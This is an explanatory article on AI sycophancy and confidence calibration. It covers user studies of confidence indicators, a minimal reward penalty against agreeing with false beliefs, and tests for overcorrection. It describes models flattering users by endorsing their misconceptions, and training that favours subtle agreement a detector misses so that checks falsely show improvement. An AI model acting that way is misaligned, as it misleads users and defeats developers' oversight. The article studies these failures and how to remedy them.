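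High-confidence indicators raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Whether the answer was right made almost exactly the same difference. The indicator had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so people did not combine it with their own judgment to spot errors. An indicator like this is only as useful as it is accurate, and a badly calibrated one makes errors more believable.

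All these effects were small, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to verbal labels, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest trust. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer mattered. Trust rose by 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. It fell particularly sharply when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence indicator, so the researchers suggest that a cautious indicator may be safer than a bold one.

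An advantage of sources is that users can check them. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, reading the sources was among the most common ways to verify an answer, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least. But interviewees said they skip the sources when in a hurry, and some had received links to websites that didn't exist. The experiment used a single screenshot of someone else's question, so it doesn't show whether people learn over weeks how far to trust a particular label.

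### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

A model can state its confidence honestly when asked and still give in to a user who is wrong, so agreement needs its own remedy. Shapira and colleagues derive one from their analysis of how training reweights replies. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA,

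where A is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)).

Here log is the natural logarithm, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the average weights, exp(βr), that training gives to the starting model's agreeing and correcting replies. If m₁ is larger, training favours agreement. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), and this value of λ makes the two averages equal. If m₁ is smaller, no penalty is necessary.

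In the muscle example, where every agreeing reply scores 0.49 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.49. When a few replies have extreme scores, the penalty can also depend on β. Suppose again that every correcting reply scores 1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 1% score 5. At β = 0.5 the formula gives a penalty of zero, because training reduces agreement without one. At β = 2 it gives about 1.7, so a developer who increases the pressure has to recalculate the penalty.

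Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group of replies unchanged, so training can still favour replies that correct the user clearly and politely over curt ones.

The guarantee only rules out increases in agreement. If supervised fine-tuning has already produced a model that agrees with a false belief 90% of the time, the corrected training leaves that rate at 90%. To lower it to 10%, the developer would have to increase the penalty by another 4.4/β, or 1.1 points at β = 4.

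Calculating a penalty for every prompt also takes too much computation, so the researchers propose a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. This would not help in the earlier example, where training raised agreement to 75% on some prompts and lowered it to 6% on the others. The average hardly changed, so the penalty would be almost zero.

### The agreement detector

Shapira and colleagues proved these properties but did not train a model with the correction. They cite an earlier test in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and using the result to select the best of several replies. A linear probe of the model's internal activity can provide such a measure. The test shows that penalising agreement can work, but it does not show that the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training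 than a cruder one.

The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement, and agreement can be subtle. A reply may mention only facts that favour the user's view without ever saying "you're right". Suppose the detector misses 5% of agreeing replies in the muscle example. Training at β = 4 with the penalty of 0.49 then favours those replies. The actual rate of agreement rises from 30% to 36%, while the rate the detector measures falls from 28.5% to 26%. A developer who used the same detector to check the result would conclude that the model had improved.

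The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, because the penalty applies only to those. This is straightforward when questions have an answer key, but disputed or personal questions require the same judgments about truth that raters made unreliably.

### Changing the raters, the data or the instructions

Collecting better preferences is a more direct remedy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people should not rate replies to their own prompts. This is untested, but a simple calculation shows when it would matter. Suppose people who hold a misconception prefer a reply that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers that reply 20% of the time.

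| Who rates the replies | Preference for agreement | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The users who stated the misconception | 80% | +1.39 |
| Other people, 40% of whom share it | 44% | −0.24 |
| Other people, 70% of whom share it | 62% | +0.49 |

If strangers rated replies instead of the users who wrote the prompts, accurate replies would score higher than agreeing ones when only a minority holds the misconception, but agreeing replies would keep a smaller lead when it is popular. Strangers would help less if raters favour agreement because it seems kind, since they may prefer the kind reply too. To test this conjecture, researchers could have both the user who wrote each prompt and a stranger rate the same replies, then train one model on each set of ratings. Companies that gave up users' own ratings would lose information about what users wanted, which a stranger may not know.

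Shapira and colleagues also say their results support replacing some human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by other models. This removes the individual rater's bias but may introduce another bias, since the reward models they tested scored agreement higher on about a third of prompts.

Another option is to fine-tune the model on artificial examples. A useful set would pair each claim with users who believe it, users who reject it and users who express no view, and give the same correct answer every time. The user's opinion then doesn't help the model predict the answer. If the examples included only mistaken users, the model could learn to contradict people instead.

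Instructions are even easier to apply. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy first made GPT-5.4-mini better at resisting a mistaken user but less satisfying to talk to, so a company that judges instructions by user ratings might remove it.

### Overcorrection and how to test for it

A model that disputes everything gets a perfect score on a test in which every user is wrong. To catch this, a test has to vary the user's belief and the truth independently. Researchers could take a set of yes-or-no claims, half of them true, and present each one with a user who believes it, with a user who rejects it and with no stated view. They would then measure how often the model agrees with users who are right (s) and with users who are wrong (w). From these,

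accuracy = (s + 1 − w) / 2
lean towards the user = (s + w − 1) / 2.

A model that ignores the user's opinion has a lean of zero. These are some imaginary models:

| Model | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Accuracy | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| Sycophantic | 95% | 45% | 75% | +20 points |
| Ignores the user's view | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
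| Overcorrected | 60% | 5% | 77.5% | −17.5 points |
| Always disputes | 0% | 0% | 50% | −50 points |

A test with only mistaken users would rank the last model first, although it is no more accurate than the one that always agrees. The prompts without a stated view show what the model answers without a user's opinion to influence it. A lean of zero is not always ideal, because a user's opinion can be evidence, especially if the user is an expert and the model is unsure, so the test should also vary how much the user is likely to know.

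The agreement penalty could overcorrect if a developer applied it to every prompt. For example, if a model agrees with a true belief 70% of the time and the reward is otherwise neutral, a penalty of 0.49 at β = 4 would reduce that rate to 25%.

A model that hedges everything can also look good on a test that counts only how many of its errors people accept, but people will reject many of its right answers too. *When Should I Trust This?* cites an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct ones. A fair evaluation therefore includes how many right answers people accept, as the LACIE study did, and a measure such as AUROC that a constant confidence can't improve. Some underconfidence may still be worthwhile where errors have serious consequences, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning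 for confidence calibration* defines a range of rewards that favour either underconfidence or overconfidence.

### Scores of recent models

Independent tests from 2026 show that these problems persist, but the tests measure different things and their results can't be combined into a single ranking. Several of the 15 frontier models tested for calibration in *ConfidenceBench* did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

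In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check that made models abstain when their two answers disagreed. The results give a rough idea of how many right answers are lost when models are more cautious. For every ten errors the check prevented, Gemini 3 Pro lost about five right answers, Grok 4 four, Claude Opus 4.5 three and GPT-5 two. The trade-off was therefore much better for GPT-5 than for Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3 Pro still made the fewest errors. Developers have since released newer models.

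In Naveed and Fain's sycophancy test, a simulated user pressed GPT-5.4-mini to give a wrong answer, so the scores don't measure whether the model would also resist a user who was right. The same question applies to the scores developers publish in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A low sycophancy rate is reassuring only if the developer also reports how often the model agreed with users who were correct.
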